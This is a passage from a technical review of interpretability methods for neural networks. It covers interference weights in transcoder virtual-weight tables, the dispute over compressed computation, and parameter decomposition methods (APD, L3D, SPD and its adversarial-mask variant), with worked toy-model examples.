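Adding e back makes the output exact again, but computing e requires running the original MLP, and no virtual weight accounts for any part of it. The table therefore omits whatever the MLP does that the transcoder failed to learn, which can be a lot. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of all later MLP layers. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the lowest error was 11.5%. When they ran that model on transcoder features without the correction, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. Matching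 tokens don't show that the two models reached them by the same steps.

### Why shared dimensions force extra connections

Suppose a dictionary were perfect, with exactly the features the network uses and no error. The table would still contain connections that serve no purpose. An informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) explains why. Say that the network needs a connection of strength wᵢⱼ from feature i in one layer, with direction xᵢ, to feature j in the next, with direction yⱼ. Each such connection is a rank-one piece, and the weight matrix has to hold all of them at once:

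W = the sum over all i and j of wᵢⱼ yⱼxᵢᵀ

Now measure the connection from feature k to feature l in this matrix. If all directions have length one, the result is

yₗᵀWxₖ = the sum over all i and j of wᵢⱼ (xᵢ·xₖ)(yⱼ·yₗ)

If the features in each layer are perpendicular, every term is zero except wₖₗ, the correct value. If they overlap, every other connection also contributes to the result. For example, a single needed connection of strength 1 produces a connection of 0.25 between two other features if each has a dot product of 0.5 with the needed pair's feature in the same layer.

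The three-feature network is meant to copy each feature to the output, so its table should be the identity. The actual table, WᵀW, has ones on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. No other choice of directions would have given the identity, because any map that passes through two dimensions has rank at most two, and the identity has rank three.

The −0.5 entries have no effect on the output for (1, 0, 0), but they turn (1, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0). If only the entry that connects feature 1 to output 2 is set to zero, the output for (1, 0, 0) stays the same, and the second output for (1, 1, 0) rises from 0.5 to the correct value of 1. As long as the features are never negative, this change can't make any output worse. The entry is harmful if the features sometimes occur together in the data and irrelevant if they never do, and in both cases it is an interference weight. But nobody can delete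 it from the network itself, because the table with that entry set to zero has rank three.

Overlap can sometimes help. In the networks in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the arrangement of correlated features made interference reinforce the signal, and Anthropic's note also mentions that weights in superposition can interfere constructively. The term "interference weight", as used here, excludes connections that arise from overlap and improve the output.

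### Strong connections between features that never meet

Ameisen and colleagues found signs of the problem in their 18-layer model. One feature made the model more likely to name a game, but many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games. They also examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the one-in-a-million largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined two features that were never active together. Some of these connections may matter on rarer text. Large negative weights are harder to judge, because the weight itself may keep the second feature inactive.

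One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how much the two features are active together. With aᵢ for the activation of the earlier feature, aⱼ for that of the later one and E for the average over a large text sample, the two versions are

ERA = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢ, counted only when aⱼ > 0]

TWERA = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

The first, expected residual attribution, is the average contribution that feature i makes while feature j is active. The second, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more weight to inputs that strongly activate feature j. Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA removed many of the unrelated ones, but it also moved many tiny virtual weights close to the top because the features they joined were so often active together. A high TWERA can therefore reflect the text more than the weights. Neither measure handles inhibition well, since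 a feature that successfully suppresses another is rarely active alongside it.

The other remedy was to study fewer features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made arithmetic sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5.

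### A toy model with a known answer

In a real model, nobody knows which connections the network needs, so it is hard to tell whether a filter removes the right ones. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) built networks in which the needed connections are known. They call the work preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

Their first network is a larger version of the three-feature example, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature present 2% of the time. They trained it twice from different random starting points and compared the virtual weights. The needed connections were clearly positive both times, but an interference weight in one network did not predict the same weight in the other.

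That network was too easy, because its needed weights were mostly larger than its interference weights. In real models the two overlap in size. A second network therefore has a more complicated job, which is to compute

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a known 128 × 128 table in which most entries are zero and every entry of v is −0.1. The network has only 16 dimensions between input and output:

y′ = ReLU(W_up W_down x + b)

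The virtual weights are the entries of U = W_up W_down. Here, the needed and spurious weights overlap so much in size that no threshold separates them.

Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. In the first, interference is the observed weight minus an ideal weight. In the second, a weight is real if removing it noticeably increases the network's loss, and interference otherwise. The results can differ: if the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8, the first definition gives interference of −0.2, while the second treats the whole 0.8 as real. Both require too much computation for a large model, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features.

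They therefore tested four heuristics that take less compute: the size of the weight, the ERA, the TWERA and how often the two features are active together. They tested these against the second definition, counting a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The results looked much more promising when the score reflected how much each real weight mattered than when it only counted the real weights a heuristic found.

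Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rebuilt the second network but froze W_down during training. They let an algorithm learn the ranking instead. At each step it keeps a randomly chosen number of the highest-scoring weights, turns the others down, measures the loss and adjusts the scores. This ranking, and another based on gradients, did far better than the 2025 heuristics. They also object to removing weights one at a time, since the effects may not add up. In the three-feature network, for example, two −0.5 entries reduce the first output from 1 to 0 on the input (1, 1, 1). Removing either one cuts the squared error in that output from 1 to 0.25, a reduction of 0.75, but removing both reduces it by 1, not 1.5.

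When the weights were kept in the learned order, the loss at some point fell below that of the complete network, as one would expect if some weights are harmful. This also means the filtered table is a better network than the original, so it no longer fully describes what the original does. Olah and colleagues note that interference weights are real connections, and mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think alignment work can probably ignore interference weights, but are not fully convinced.

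### Every connection in a one-layer language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied the question in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so each path through it is an exact product of matrices. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on the MLP layer and wrote out every virtual weight. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens of the vocabulary and the 1,024 positions in the text, and the outputs are the scores of the 4,096 possible next tokens.

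| Connection | Product of matrices | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to next-token score | W_U W_E | 21 million |
| Feature to next-token score | W_U W_dec | 17 million |
| Input to next-token score, through a head | W_U W_O W_V W_E | 84 million |
| Input to feature | W_enc W_E | 21 million |
| Input to feature, through a head | W_enc W_O W_V W_E | 84 million |
| Input to input, setting a head's attention | W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E | 105 million |

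W_E holds the token and position embeddings, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The families with heads have one table for each of the four heads. In total, the tables contain about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The expanded model gives exactly the original's output when the transcoder's error is added to the scores at each token. Turner and colleagues passed this error through without scoring it, so their measurements don't cover that part of the computation.

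They measure two properties of a weight. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, regardless of whether the effect is good. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ × the average of Varₚ(a)

Here a lists how much the weight changes each next-token score, and the variance gives each token a weight equal to its predicted probability p. A variance is the right measure because adding the same amount to every score changes no probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of token j, the formula becomes

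½w² × the average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where s is the activation of the source. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 is thus over 100 times less effective than a weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 0.3, if both sources have an activation of one.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. It is positive for a helpful weight and negative for a harmful one. For the same kind of connection it is the average of

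log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if j is the correct next token, otherwise 0)

Effectiveness takes little enough compute that the researchers calculated it for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes a lot of compute for connections that don't lead directly to a score. Determining its sign also takes a lot of text, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. For the full set of weights, the researchers measured helpfulness on random samples.

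### When the largest weights mislead

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter that appears in capitals in some paper titles in its training text, by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. In the helpfulness formula, the second term is always zero because "utions" is never correct, and the first is negative for any positive weight, so the connection can only do harm on this text. It has little effect because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals.

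This is strong evidence that interference weights exist in trained language models. The connection runs directly from an input token to an output token, so a badly trained transcoder can't explain it.

Sometimes, however, the largest weights are meaningful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European". These large weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. Another feature, for the ends of words in French and other European languages, is an intermediate case. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down, but some harmful weights remain near the top with the helpful ones.

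A large weight can also be misleading because another path cancels its effect. One feature activates on line breaks in blocks of computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way, so the two paths together add little more than a constant. The direct weight from the line-break token is weak, and the weights from other kinds of white space are strongly negative. Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, then checked how the inputs combined on real text. They found that attention to nearby code activates the feature, while the negative weights stop it from activating on white space that isn't a line break.

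### How much remains after filtering

Across the six families, the most effective weights were almost all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Below that level, effectiveness could not separate helpful weights from harmful ones.

The researchers then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The complete model has a loss of 3.38 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and guessing uniformly among the tokens would give 8.32.

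| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 million |
| 70% | 0.011 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.070 | 50 million |

A rise of 0.070 nats increases perplexity by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first did much worse at every stage. But after the 85% cut, the table still has about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Cutting the table to 1% of its full size, roughly the size of the original model, badly damaged the predictions.

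A better ranking might not help much, because many of the weights seem to be useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The 47.6% is hard to interpret by itself, because measurement noise would make about half of all negligible weights look helpful. But tens of percent of the weights still had helpfulness statistically distinguishable from zero, which in a table this size means tens of millions of connections for a single layer.

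By adding up helpfulness across the sample, Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of weights provide 90% of the total, and the most helpful 13.6% provide 99%. The smaller set would contain about eight million weights, nearly three times the number in the original model, which might be acceptable if each were easy to understand. But finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight. The estimate also assumes that the effects of removing individual weights add together, which Arora and colleagues dispute.

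Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still too dense in this basis to interpret, and suspect that scoring the weights differently would not help much. They attribute this more to the basis than to the network, since the same network can have a dense table in one basis and a sparse one in another. If the model handles tokens by language or part of speech, for instance, a few connections between those groups might replace thousands between individual tokens. Their transcoder also has some polysemantic features, and the four heads probably each serve several functions. An alternative is to force most weights to zero during training, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). This produces a different network, although the paper also describes training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that convert between their representations.

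Components found in the weights themselves are another candidate for a better basis. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference there, because components in successive layers also interact through the residual stream, and multiplying them together gives virtual weights too.

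## Parameter components found by attribution and by gradients

Nothing in the training of a feature dictionary keeps the connections between its features few. Braun and colleagues propose decomposing the weights directly.

### Why parameter space

A parameter component is a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. The zero vector implements none of the network's mechanisms and the full parameter vector implements all of them, so vectors in between may implement individual mechanisms. A component can span several neurons, attention heads or layers. It can also have a rank above one, which lets it act on a feature that needs more than one direction.

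Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons spread across several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that a single vector in parameter space implements this fact. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output on inputs that use the fact, while deleting the vector should make no difference on any other input.

Braun and colleagues also hope to avoid feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks a feature into ever narrower ones. If a layer only applies a linear map to d dimensions, a transcoder can keep lowering its loss by adding finer features. Parameter components must add up to the layer's weights, so they argue that one component of rank d would be the best description. But the best description also depends on the inputs. The matrix that compresses the three-feature network is also a linear map, and three components describe it better than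 one because most inputs use only one of the three.

### Three aims and a description length

Linear parameter decomposition is their name for methods that write the trained parameters θ* as a sum,

θ* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

in which most components are unnecessary on any given input. The components should sum to the weights (faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible on each input (minimality), and each should span as few ranks and layers as possible (simplicity).

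Components can meet the first two aims without reflecting how the original network works. For example, all but one could be specialist networks, each good at one task, and the last could be whatever remains after subtracting them all from θ*. The components would then sum exactly to the weights, and one specialist at a time would give the right output. Braun and colleagues rule this out by requiring the output to stay the same when one removes the unneeded components partially or in any combination. Adding half of the leftover component to a specialist would generally ruin its output.

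The aims come from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest description of the data is the best. Suppose it takes α bits to state how much a rank-one component matters on an input. Stating this for all C components takes αC bits. If only a few are active, it is shorter to list those, at an extra cost of log₂C bits each to identify them. A component of higher rank needs α bits for each rank but only one label, so the total for an input x is

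L(x) = the sum over active components of (log₂C + α × rank)

where the rank is added up over all the matrices the component covers. With 1,024 components and α = 8, the full list takes 8,192 bits, while listing five active rank-one components takes 90.

This also gives a rule for when two pieces count as one mechanism. In the same example, merging two rank-one components saves 10 bits on every input that uses both and adds 8 bits on every input that uses only one. Increasing α makes merging less worthwhile, and when α is large enough, every component has rank one. At α = 0, all the components merge into one, which is the whole network. The number of mechanisms therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of α.

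### How APD works

Gradient descent can't directly minimise a rank or a count of active components, because neither changes smoothly. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) uses substitutes for both. It starts by running the original network on an input x and computing the gradient of each output with respect to all the weights. The attribution of component c is

A_c(x) = √(the average over outputs o of (∇f_o(x) · P_c)²)

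which estimates how much the output would change without that component. APD then keeps the components with the highest attributions and adds them up to get a smaller parameter vector κ(x). The number kept, k, is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others. Finally, APD runs the network again with κ(x) as its weights and adjusts the components to reduce

L = L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity

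L_faithfulness = the sum over all weights of (θ* − ΣP_c)²

L_minimality = D(f(x, θ*), f(x, κ(x)))

L_simplicity = the sum of sᵖ over the strengths s of the selected components

Here D measures the difference between two outputs, and the strengths are the singular values of each component's matrices. The experiments used p = 0.9 or 1. For the same sum of squares, these powers favour a few large strengths over many small ones, which keeps the rank low.

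In the three-feature network, minimality favours the three-piece split, which needs only one piece for any single feature. On the input (1, 0, 0), for example, the piece for feature 1 has a positive attribution and the other two have none.

The attribution is only an estimate. This network uses W twice, so if a fraction t of the first piece is missing, the first output is (1 − t)². The gradient at t = 0 gives an estimated drop of 2 for deleting the whole piece, but the actual drop is 1.

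The second run can also reproduce the output through different internal steps, so in some experiments Braun and colleagues trained it to match some of the original's hidden activations as well. They regard the right amount of matching as an open problem. Theories of superposition predict that unused components add noise to the hidden activations and that a later nonlinearity removes it, so a good decomposition shouldn't have to reproduce all of that noise.

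### Tests on toy models

Braun and colleagues first applied APD to the toy model of superposition, where the correct decomposition has one component per feature. They compared each column of W with the matching column of the closest component.

| Features | Dimensions | Average cosine similarity | Average length relative to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.996 | 0.935 |

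The directions were almost perfect, but the components were 7–11% too short. Since the components still summed to W, the missing part of each column must have been in other components. The smaller network was also harder to decompose, and APD succeeded only when the attributions came from the decomposed model instead of the original.

The next network has 100 features, a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions and one MLP layer of 50 neurons. A fixed matrix gives each feature a random direction in the stream, and the network learns to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each feature. The stream already carries xᵢ, so the MLP appears to need to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation. The trained network had a lower loss than a naive network that gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the rest.

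APD started with 130 components, because some stop being active during training, and found one for each of the 100 features. Each component used largely the same neurons that the original network used for that feature. Braun and colleagues tested the components by deleting a random half of them. The error usually stayed low if the components for the active features were kept, and rose sharply if they were deleted. Deleting supposedly unrelated components also sometimes caused large errors, because a few components contained part of a second feature's function.

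Inputs had one active feature on average, but k was set to 1.28 so that batches would rarely have too few components. As a result, APD spread some features over several components. Lowering k to 1 reduced this spreading but produced more components that handled two features.

A third network divided the 50 neurons between two layers. APD again found components for individual features that spanned both layers, but more components handled two features. Limiting components to rank one in each layer largely solved both problems in this network. APD did worse on a hand-built network that computes four trigonometric functions, using ten neurons for each. Even in an example that Braun and colleagues call cherry-picked, some components had weights where the original network had none.

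### The dispute over compressed computation

Computation in superposition means using the sparsity of the inputs to compute more nonlinear functions than there are neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network might be doing something subtly different, so they gave it a separate name. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to an unintended feature of its design.

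Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly perpendicular. When the network reads the features back from the residual stream, it therefore gets (I − M)x instead of x, where I is the identity and M is a matrix of small errors. The target is x + ReLU(x), so the MLP has to supply

ReLU(x) + Mx

and its target for each feature contains small amounts of the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that training the original network is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on this target.

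When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. The naive solution ignores half the features, and each ignored feature adds 1/6 to the squared error, so the average is 0.0833 per active feature. A network trained with M returned to the naive loss as soon as training continued without it, which suggests that M does more than help training find a good solution. Increasing M also lowered the loss, up to a point. These results are strong evidence that the advantage comes from M, although they did not fully work out how the network uses it. A network they built from M alone beat the naive loss but did not match the trained one.

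The dispute weakens one of APD's main tests. APD did separate the weights by input feature, and the deletion results still hold. But if the network does not compute 100 ReLU functions in superposition, decomposing it is not evidence that APD can decompose a network that does.

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) offers a repaired version. Heimersheim also worked on both earlier papers. The new version has no residual connection, which removes M, and is trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The higher power favours handling every feature moderately well. For example, an error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another gives a sum of squares of 1, while an error of 0.7 on both gives 0.98. With fourth powers, the sums are 1 and 0.48.

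When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the new network with squared error, it still learned half the features and ignored the rest. When they raised the error to a higher power in the loss, the error was nearly equal across all 100 features for every power they tried, from 2.5 to 8. Under the fourth-power loss, the naive solution was about 28 times worse than the trained network. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature that used the same number of neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature. They plan to test APD and its successor on the new network, whose mechanism they now largely understand. The original network remains a poor test of computation in superposition.

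### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, take the gradients themselves as the thing to decompose. Their method, L3D, pairs each input x with a reference y, which is the network's output on another randomly chosen input. It then computes

g = ∇D(f(x, W), y), evaluated at the trained weights

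This gradient shows which weight changes would move the output towards or away from the reference. A separate reference is necessary because the difference between an output and itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero.

L3D learns two matrices. V_in turns g into one coefficient for each of a chosen number of directions, and V_out turns coefficients back into a gradient. Only the largest 10% of coefficients in a batch survive in between, giving a reconstruction ĝ. Training minimises

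L = ‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖

which is the length of the part left unexplained, relative to the whole gradient. The columns of V_out are the learned directions in parameter space, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks. L3D restricts them to low rank, which saves memory.

| Toy task | Network | Subnetworks | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce each feature | 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | 19% |
| Output fixed mixtures of the features | 10 features in 5 dimensions | 10 | 6.4% |
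| Square each feature | 5 features, 4 hidden layers of 10 neurons | 5 | 32% |

In each case, every subnetwork matched one input feature. For the five features in two dimensions, the directions were nearly parallel to the true ones. Chrisman and colleagues relate the 19% error to interference when several features are active. They attribute much of the 32% error to the 10% limit, which allows only half a subnetwork per input when there are five subnetworks. For the mixtures, the subnetworks recovered the mixing coefficients up to scale, with an r² of 0.92.

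Changing the weights along one subnetwork at a time mainly affected the outputs for the matching feature, even in the squaring network, though large enough changes began to affect other features' outputs.

Chrisman and colleagues also ran a first trial of L3D on parts of two real models, using 100 subnetworks for each. In an attention block of TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories, the error was 40%. One subnetwork mattered most for predicting "you" after "Thank", and another for predicting "a" after "Once upon". They found most of the subnetworks interpretable. In a block of the image model MobileNetV3-small, the error was 23%, but the subnetworks seemed harder to interpret and 40% of them were never active. These trials were mostly qualitative, and neither model has a known correct decomposition to compare the results with.

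### What a gradient direction can show

For one matrix and one input vector a, the gradient is a rank-one matrix that reads along a and writes along the direction to which D is most sensitive. The weights affect this gradient only through the output. A gradient direction therefore shows where a small change to the weights would matter, but not how much of the trained weights lies along it; for example, a weight of zero can have a large gradient.

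L3D does not require its directions to sum to the weights, so they are not parameter-faithful. They have length one and an arbitrary sign, so a subnetwork can point the opposite way from the weights it corresponds to. A good fit also doesn't establish a mechanism's rank. In another toy model, 30 features came in groups of five that were always active together, so each group's mechanism should have had rank five, but rank-one directions fitted the gradients almost as well as rank-five ones.

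A gradient can also be zero for a weight that matters. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a − 2b) outputs zero when a and b are both 1. The gradients for both weights are also zero, because a small change to either leaves the neuron inactive. Yet setting the −2 weight to zero would raise the output to 1. Chrisman and colleagues found that local gradients worked surprisingly well in their experiments, but they doubt whether this holds for every circuit. They also ask whether a method that looks for sparsely used directions should include "scaffolding" that every output relies on.

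### Obstacles to using APD on larger models

APD's attributions, like L3D's gradients, can underestimate the effect of deleting a component. For instance, a saturated softmax can make the gradient tiny even where the deletion would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues add that attribution methods sometimes fail basic sanity checks.

Memory is another problem, since each component is as large as the whole network. Decomposing a network of 100 million weights into 10,000 components would require storing a trillion numbers. Braun and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, memory grows with the square of the number of parameters. They suggest limiting components to low rank and fewer layers, or decomposing one layer at a time.

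The results also depend heavily on the settings, especially k. In the toy models, the researchers knew how many features were active and could choose k accordingly, but nobody knows the right number for a language model. The simplicity loss adds up ranks matrix by matrix, so it can penalize a computation spread over two layers more than essentially the same computation in one.

Bushnaq and colleagues made small changes to two toy models. They inserted an identity matrix between the two layers of the toy model of superposition and made the cross-layer network deeper. They found both modified models too difficult to decompose correctly with APD, and turned to a method that trains rank-one subcomponents by ablating them.

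## Parameter components found by ablation

APD uses gradients to estimate how removing a component would affect the output. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead removes components at random during training and measures the effect.

### How SPD works

SPD starts by writing each weight matrix as an approximate sum of C subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

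Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors u and v, and its strength is the product of their lengths. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million. The number of subcomponents, C, can be larger than the rank of the matrix.

The method then has to find which subcomponents an input needs. The causal importance g of a subcomponent is the fraction of it, from 0 to 1, that must remain for the output to stay the same. One can remove any fraction of the subcomponent if g is 0, up to 5% of it if g is 0.95, and none of it if g is 1.

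Measuring g directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a tiny network for each subcomponent to predict it. The only input to this network is the subcomponent's activation, v·a, where a is the vector that enters the matrix. It has one hidden layer, usually of 16 neurons, and a final step limits its output to the range from 0 to 1. SPD then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and calculates a mask:

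m = g + (1 − g)r

The mask therefore lies somewhere between g and 1. Multiplying each subcomponent by its mask gives a new matrix for this input,

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_Cu_Cv_Cᵀ

and the network runs again with the new matrices. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the small networks together to reduce

L = L_faithfulness + β₁L_stochastic + β₂L_layerwise + β₃L_importance

L_faithfulness = the average over all weights of (W − Σu_cv_cᵀ)²

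L_stochastic = D(f(x, W), f(x, W′))

L_layerwise = the same difference with only one matrix masked at a time, averaged over the matrices

L_importance = the sum over all subcomponents of gᵖ

D measures the difference between two outputs. L_layerwise gives a less noisy signal than a loss that masks everything at once. Without L_importance, the small networks could set every g to 1, which would make every mask 1, so no ablations would be tested.

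In a sparse autoencoder, a penalty on squared activations would be lower if a feature with activation 1 split into two half-strength copies, because 0.5² + 0.5² is only 0.5. SPD can safely use a power of p = 2 because its penalty applies to importance values. If a subcomponent splits into two halves, both are still necessary, so each has an importance of 1 and the penalty doubles.

APD passes gradients only through the components it selects, so a component it wrongly leaves out can't improve. In SPD, even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 usually has a mask above 0, so it still receives a gradient.

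### Masks on the three-feature network

This example splits the three-feature network into one piece per feature. The network uses W twice, and the masks apply both times. Any negative value in the middle column becomes zero.

| Input | Output with masks m₁, m₂, m₃ | Causal importances |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (m₁², 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (m₁² − ½m₁m₂, m₂² − ½m₁m₂, 0) | 1, 1, 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | m₁² − ½m₁(m₂ + m₃), and likewise for the other two | 1, 1, 1 |

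On the input (1, 0, 0), the second and third masks do not appear in the output, so scaling those pieces by any amount from 0 to 1, separately or together, leaves the output at (1, 0, 0). The first piece has to stay whole, because if its importance fell to 0.5, its mask would vary between 0.5 and 1, and the squared error would average about 0.22. L_importance would fall by 0.5 at p = 1, but at the weight of 0.003 that Bushnaq and colleagues used for their smallest toy model, that would lower the total loss by only 0.0015.

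The two-piece split from the start of the report needs an average of 1.67 pieces for each single-feature input. A split with one piece per feature needs only 1, so L_importance favours it.

### What SPD found in toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the APD experiments with SPD. For the toy model with five features in two dimensions, they started with 20 subcomponents. Five came to match the columns of W, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The cosine similarity was 1.000 both here and with 40 features in ten dimensions, and the lengths were within 1% of the correct values. APD's components were 7–11% too short. SPD avoids this shrinkage because it penalises importances, not strengths.

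They then inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix in the middle of the smaller model, the change that had made APD fail. SPD again found five subcomponents for W, and it found two for the identity matrix. All five features pass through that matrix, but it acts on them all in the same way. Nearly every input needs both of its subcomponents, so many other pairs that sum to the identity would have worked about as well.

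In the compressed-computation network, SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per feature, although the matrix has rank at most 50. It split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that were active together whatever the input, which suggests a single mechanism of rank 50. APD had split the same output matrix into about 100 components, one per feature. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's split was wrong because k was badly chosen. Both splits add up to the matrix, so the question is which pieces one can remove without changing the output. SPD tests this directly, which is a good reason to prefer its split.

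SPD also succeeded on versions of this network with two and three MLP layers, although the results depended on the random starting point and on the weight β₃. When β₃ was too low, one feature used several subcomponents, and when it was too high, the importances fell well below 1 and the output matrix split into roughly one piece per feature. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that much of this splitting came from a technical choice that allowed masks to go slightly below zero.

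In the tests where SPD separated the features, their directions at the matrix's input were linearly independent, so each feature could have a read direction that responds to it and ignores the rest. The tests leave out a harder case, in which a matrix receives more features than it has input dimensions and no such set of read directions exists. This may happen in a language model.

### Why every combination must be removable

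A simpler test would delete all the unimportant components at once and check the output. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample, an extreme version of the specialist networks in the discussion of APD. Their decomposition has one component θₓ for each input x in the training data. This component gives the right output on x by itself, and has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. A leftover component, with an importance of 0 everywhere, makes the components sum to the network's weights. This decomposition passes the test, but it is a lookup table of the training data, and one could build it without studying how the network works.

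The three-feature network gives a small example of this. Suppose each of the three pieces reads its own feature but all three write the same direction, (1, 0), and a leftover piece makes the sum correct. On (1, 0, 0), the first piece alone gives the correct output, (1, 0, 0). Keeping the second piece as well changes the output to (1, 1, 0). With the genuine pieces, keeping the second one doesn't change the output. A test that allows any combination of unimportant pieces to remain therefore detects the false split, which the simpler test would miss.

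Two pieces can also cancel. If we add to the genuine split a piece P that reads feature 1 and writes w₂, along with its negative, −P, the sum is still W. On (1, 0, 0), deleting both has no effect, but deleting only −P changes the output to (1, 0.5, 0). SPD must therefore count both as important on this input, which adds two to the importance total, so training favors removing the pair. The three genuine pieces cancel in the same way on (1, 1, 1), so all three are important there, even though the network outputs zero with all of them or none of them. The first piece alone would give (1, 0, 0).

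This requirement lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the output on x₁ and another explains it on x₂. If the components outside each set can be removed in any combination, the two sets together still give the right output on both inputs. Researchers could then combine the sets for many inputs to explain a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets.

A piece can have an importance of 1 even if deleting it alone would not change the output. If either of two pieces is enough to saturate a later step, deleting one leaves the output unchanged, but deleting both changes it. Minimality then gives one piece an importance of 1 and the other 0, although both play the same role in the network. Christensen and Riggs also caution in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) that ablations are not truly causal, because pieces interact inside the model.

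### Worst-case masks

Random masks can miss serious failures. Suppose the output is wrong only when 20 particular unimportant pieces all have masks below 0.1. Random masks would produce that combination once in 10²⁰ draws, so L_stochastic would stay low and training would never correct the problem. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without searching for bad masks, then found masks that made its output worse than random guessing.

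Their 2026 method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore adds a search for the worst masks:

L_adversarial = the maximum over all r of D(f(x, W), f(x, W′))

The search changes the r values by gradient ascent on the error and moves any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. It cannot remove an important piece, because that piece's mask is 1 whatever r is. VPD cannot find the true maximum, so it makes three updates per training step and carries the r values over to the next step instead of starting again. Training might produce a decomposition that traps this search in a poor solution, so evaluation uses fresh r values and more updates.

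VPD also defines a remainder for each matrix,

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ)

so that the subcomponents and Δ together always sum exactly to W. Δ can have any rank, which would make it a convenient place to hide a complicated mechanism. To prevent this, VPD fixes its importance at 0 and includes it in both the random and the worst-case masks. The leftover component of the lookup table would fail this test immediately.

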